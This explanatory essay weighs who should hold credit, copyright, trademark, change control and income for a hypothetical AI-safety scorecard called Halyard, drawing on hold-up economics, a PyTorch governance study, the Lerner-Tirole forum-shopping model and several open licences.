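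A second argument for letting the builder control changes is coherence. Halyard's 40 questions depend on one another. If a committee adds three questions on data to satisfy three members, it also has to adjust the weights, and a single author is more likely to notice this. Coherence matters most while a standard is young and needs frequent corrections. But a single author can also make the same mistake in all 40 questions, so she needs other people to critique the standard, even if they don't vote on changes.

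Upkeep costs money too. Somebody has to answer users' questions and replace old test cases, or Halyard will become outdated, as many AI safety benchmarks have. This is a reason to pay whoever does the maintenance, who may no longer be the builder. It supports strict copyright only if the money has to come from selling the text, and Jack Jones earned his from FAIR software instead.

Finally, a builder may protect the standard from large firms that would like easier questions. If the consultant hands Halyard to a committee, those firms can send staff to every meeting. That is a reason to keep change control and the mark away from the companies Halyard scores, but not necessarily a reason for the consultant to hold them herself. To capture a balanced panel, a company has to win over most of the members, whereas it can buy out a single owner with one good offer.

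### The case for the adopters

If 500 companies each spend $20,000 preparing for Halyard, they invest $10 million, more than thirty times what the consultant gave up. Their use also makes a score worth having, because a bank can compare its suppliers only if most of them have one. This supports wide permission to use the text and giving the companies some say over changes. It doesn't reduce her claim to credit, and it doesn't mean that the scored companies should control the criteria, just as students shouldn't set their own exam even if they work hard for it. Buyers and people affected by AI systems also need a say.

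Adopters also have reason to fear that a single owner will raise prices. Suppose the badge costs $2,000 a year, and switching to a rival scorecard would cost a company $15,000 in new records and training. If the consultant doubles the fee, the company could save $2,000 a year by switching, but it would need seven and a half years to recover the cost, so most companies would pay the higher fee. The owner may also stop providing the scorecard, as Google is about to do with its Perspective service. These risks are reasons to limit the consultant's power over the copyright, the mark and the income, for example with a permanent licence for the text and a cap on fees.

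Economists call the pricing problem "hold-up". People invest less in something if somebody else can later change the terms. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, looked for this effect in PyTorch, software for building AI models. Meta moved PyTorch to a new foundation in September 2022. According to the Linux Foundation (2022), which hosts the new foundation, the founding members were Meta, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. Anyone could already use and modify the code, so the move changed who controlled PyTorch but not who had access to it. The move also surprised outside developers, which makes a before-and-after comparison more convincing.

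Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. The increase came from chip makers, while app developers and cloud providers contributed about as much as before. This is probably because a chip maker has to spend money making its chips work with PyTorch and could lose much of it if Meta took the software in another direction, whereas an app developer who fixes a bug benefits immediately.

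One drawback of the move was that Meta's own participation rose briefly and then fell. Meta had made over 70% of the code changes in the period, so its effort mattered a great deal, and the total number of contributors grew only slightly. PyTorch is also only one case, and it is software, not a measure of companies. (Nagle's lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis.) If the result carries over, transferring Halyard would mainly encourage firms that build audit software around it, and might do little to attract more companies that want a score.

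The adopters' last argument is accountability. If companies need a certain score to sell their products, a company that fails needs somewhere to appeal, and the public needs a way to change bad criteria. This supports moving change control to a public process and putting the mark under outside supervision. The argument is much weaker while Halyard is voluntary and customers can ignore it.

### Shopping for an endorsement

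A builder who is willing to share control still can't dictate the terms. Buyers may not trust an unknown consultant, so she may want a respected standards body to endorse Halyard, and some bodies are harder to please than others. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, describe the choice as a game with three stages:

1. The sponsor, meaning the owner of the proposal, picks a body and decides what concessions to offer users, such as free licences.
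2. The body examines the proposal, learns its true quality, and endorses or rejects it.
3. Users, who can't see the true quality themselves, decide whether to adopt it.

A strict body is less likely to endorse the proposal, but users take its endorsement more seriously. Their benefit from adopting is

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*

where *a* is the appeal that everyone can see, *b* is the hidden quality and *c* is the value of the concessions. They adopt if they expect *U* to be at least zero.

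Suppose *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and the sponsor earns 10 if users adopt, less the cost of any concessions. A strong proposal has an *a* of −2. Without an endorsement, users expect *b* to be zero and stay away. The sponsor can go to a fairly lenient body that endorses anything with a *b* of −6 or more. The average *b* of endorsed proposals is then 2, which is just enough for users to adopt.

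A weak proposal has an *a* of −8. The lenient body's endorsement wouldn't help, because users would still expect a total of −6. Without a concession, the sponsor needs a body that endorses only proposals with a *b* of at least 6, whose average *b* is 8. If the sponsor offers a concession that is worth 4 to users and leaves itself 4 worse off, users need an average *b* of only 4, so a less strict body will do.

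| Proposal | Concession | Lowest *b* that the body endorses | Chance of endorsement | Sponsor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | −6 | 80% | 8 |
| Weak | None | 6 | 20% | 2 |
| Weak | Worth 4 | −2 | 60% | 3.6 |

The weak sponsor does better by making the concession, and still faces a stricter certifier than the strong one does. If the strong sponsor made the same concession, users would adopt its proposal even without an endorsement, but it would earn 6 instead of an expected 8. Lerner and Tirole show more generally that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and concede less. A sponsor with only a few certifiers to choose from may have to concede more than it would like.

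The model predicts what terms a builder can get and doesn't address what she deserves. It fits one feature of the Model Context Protocol's history. The protocol was already popular when Anthropic gave it to a foundation, and Anthropic kept a veto for its engineers. An unknown consultant with five clients could hardly expect to keep a veto.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only corporations, approving standards by simple majority, and dating from after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body demanded, such as free patent licences or binding settlement of disputes.

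Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, as the model predicts (correlation −0.53). Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The pattern was weaker in fields with few rival bodies, which also fits the model.

However, Chiao and colleagues compared the bodies' rules and didn't observe sponsors choosing between them. Older engineering societies might demand more concessions simply out of tradition. The sample also left out bodies that had closed, and few of the bodies it included required free licences. Two of the three researchers had built the model, though they published enough of their scoring for others to challenge it. The study is decent evidence that sponsors face this trade-off in technical fields, but nobody has yet tested whether they face it in AI governance.

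### What each arrangement leaves with the builder

Creative Commons, a non-profit, writes standard copyright licences that authors can apply to their own work. Its attribution licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the text if they name the author and indicate their changes. Its no-derivatives licence lets people share exact copies, even commercially, but not altered ones. Under the no-derivatives licence, a bank could rewrite Halyard's data questions for its own staff, but it would need the consultant's permission to send the new version to its suppliers or publish a translation. Both licences are irrevocable, and neither gives anyone rights in her trademarks.

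The Joint Development Foundation's *Community Specification License 1.0* (2020) is for groups that write a standard together. Contributors let everyone copy and adapt their text, and they promise free licences to any of their patents that users of the standard would need, apart from those they exclude by a deadline. Anyone who adapts the text has to credit the working group, so the credit could leave out the first builder's name.

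The Joint Development Foundation's *Community Specification*, a set of template documents, adds rules for making decisions. No single interest may dominate, and decisions require consensus, but a "maintainer" judges whether the group has reached it and also hears appeals. The group may choose a new maintainer by consensus, but the current maintainer would presumably judge that consensus too. A builder who became sole maintainer would therefore keep much more control over changes than the word "community" implies. The Linux Foundation's *Community Specifications* presents the process as a middle way, in which a project can start small and later go to a formal international body.

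A builder can also transfer the standard to a foundation, but the contract has to settle each part of ownership. The *Open Project Rules* (2020) of OASIS, a foundation that hosts technical standards, cover the governing board, technical steering committees, licences and trademarks in separate chapters.

The first builder could also open the text and put the mark in a trust. The trustee would own the mark, license it under published rules and have no right to sell it. Creative Commons similarly places the wording of its licences in the public domain but doesn't let anyone use its name for an altered version without permission. However, it has no independent trustee, because it both wrote the licences and owns the name.

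| Arrangement | Credit | Copyright | Name and mark | Change control | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution licence | The builder | She keeps it, but anyone may copy and adapt the text | She keeps them | She controls only her own edition | Badge, training and software; others may sell the text too |
| No-derivatives licence | The builder | She keeps it, but anyone may share exact copies | She keeps them | Others need her permission to publish changes to the text | The same, plus fees for permission to adapt |
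| Community Specification License | The working group | Contributors keep theirs, but anyone may copy and adapt the text | The licence grants no rights in them | The group, with the maintainer judging consensus | Mostly services |
| Transfer to a foundation | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Usually the foundation | The foundation's or project's rules | Services, or a paid role |
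| Open text, mark in trust | The builder | As under the attribution licence | The trustee | A panel or editor that the trust recognises | Services, or a fee from the trust |

### Forks and the badge

People "fork" an open text when they copy it and develop it separately without the owner's permission. The attribution licence and the Community Specification License allow this, but the no-derivatives licence doesn't. The right to fork restrains an owner even if nobody exercises it. If the consultant neglected Halyard or filled it with questions that favoured her clients, her users could take the last good edition and continue without her.

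The fork would need a different name and badge. If a rival could delete Halyard's eight hardest questions and still certify companies on the other 32 under the Halyard badge, buyers couldn't tell which test a company had passed, and companies would choose the easier one. Buyers would soon learn very little from the badge, even about companies that had answered all 40.

A trademark owner who doesn't control how the mark is used can also lose it. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses and Trademarks* (2009) suggests releasing an unbranded version that anyone can adapt, and licensing the mark separately for approved versions. An author can require people to remove her name from an adaptation she dislikes, but she can't use the trademark to take back permissions she has already given under the copyright licence.

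The right to fork is less useful for a certification than for software, because the owner still controls the mark. A forked program still works, but a group that forks Halyard gets 40 questions and a badge that no bank recognises. It would have to persuade buyers again, and its scores might not be comparable with the old ones. An open licence alone therefore gives adopters little protection. They also need rules for the mark, such as a duty to admit every assessor who meets published conditions and a plan for who takes over if the owner stops.

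### Halyard at three stages

While the standard has five users, the consultant should probably keep the name, the mark and change control. Under the theory behind Yue and Nagle's study, control should go to whoever's investment adds most to the total value, and at this stage that is clearly her. A committee would slow corrections, and a dissatisfied user can leave easily.

She should also publish the text, because an unknown scorecard is more likely to be ignored than stolen. The attribution licence seems the better choice, since rivals may use her method under either licence, and her five users could continue the work if she gave up. The no-derivatives licence would, however, keep altered copies out of circulation while she fixes mistakes, and she could loosen it later, whereas she can't withdraw an attribution licence from an edition she has already released.

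With 500 users, the case for sole control is much weaker. Companies have built their records around Halyard, few of them could leave cheaply, and other firms sell software for it. A panel should now decide changes, with seats for buyers, assessors, outside experts and the scored companies, and no group should have a majority. The consultant could have a seat and a paid job as editor. A trust could hold the mark and admit other assessors. At $2,000 a company, badge fees would bring in $1 million a year, enough to pay a small staff and give the consultant a reasonable return.

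By then, however, she has little reason to agree. Lerner and Tirole's model implies that she will concede less as Halyard grows stronger, even though sharing control matters most once it is strong. Early users should therefore ask for a written promise at the start, for example that change control will pass to a panel once Halyard has 100 paying users. The promise should also bind anyone who buys Halyard from her. She may welcome this, since she gives up nothing unless she succeeds.

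If a regulator sets a minimum score, the consultant shouldn't decide alone what the law requires. Lerner and Tirole found that partially regulating sponsors' choices can do more harm than good when a standard is attractive, but users in their model can refuse the standard, while a company that needs a score of 70 to sell its software can't. The regulator should adopt a dated edition, make it free to read, hear appeals and accept more than one assessor. It should also pay the consultant for sales she loses as a result, because the public would benefit from her work.

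The first builder would keep the credit for the standard and could still sell training and advice, though not to companies she assesses. She could continue publishing newer editions for voluntary use, and the regulator would decide after public consultation whether to adopt them.
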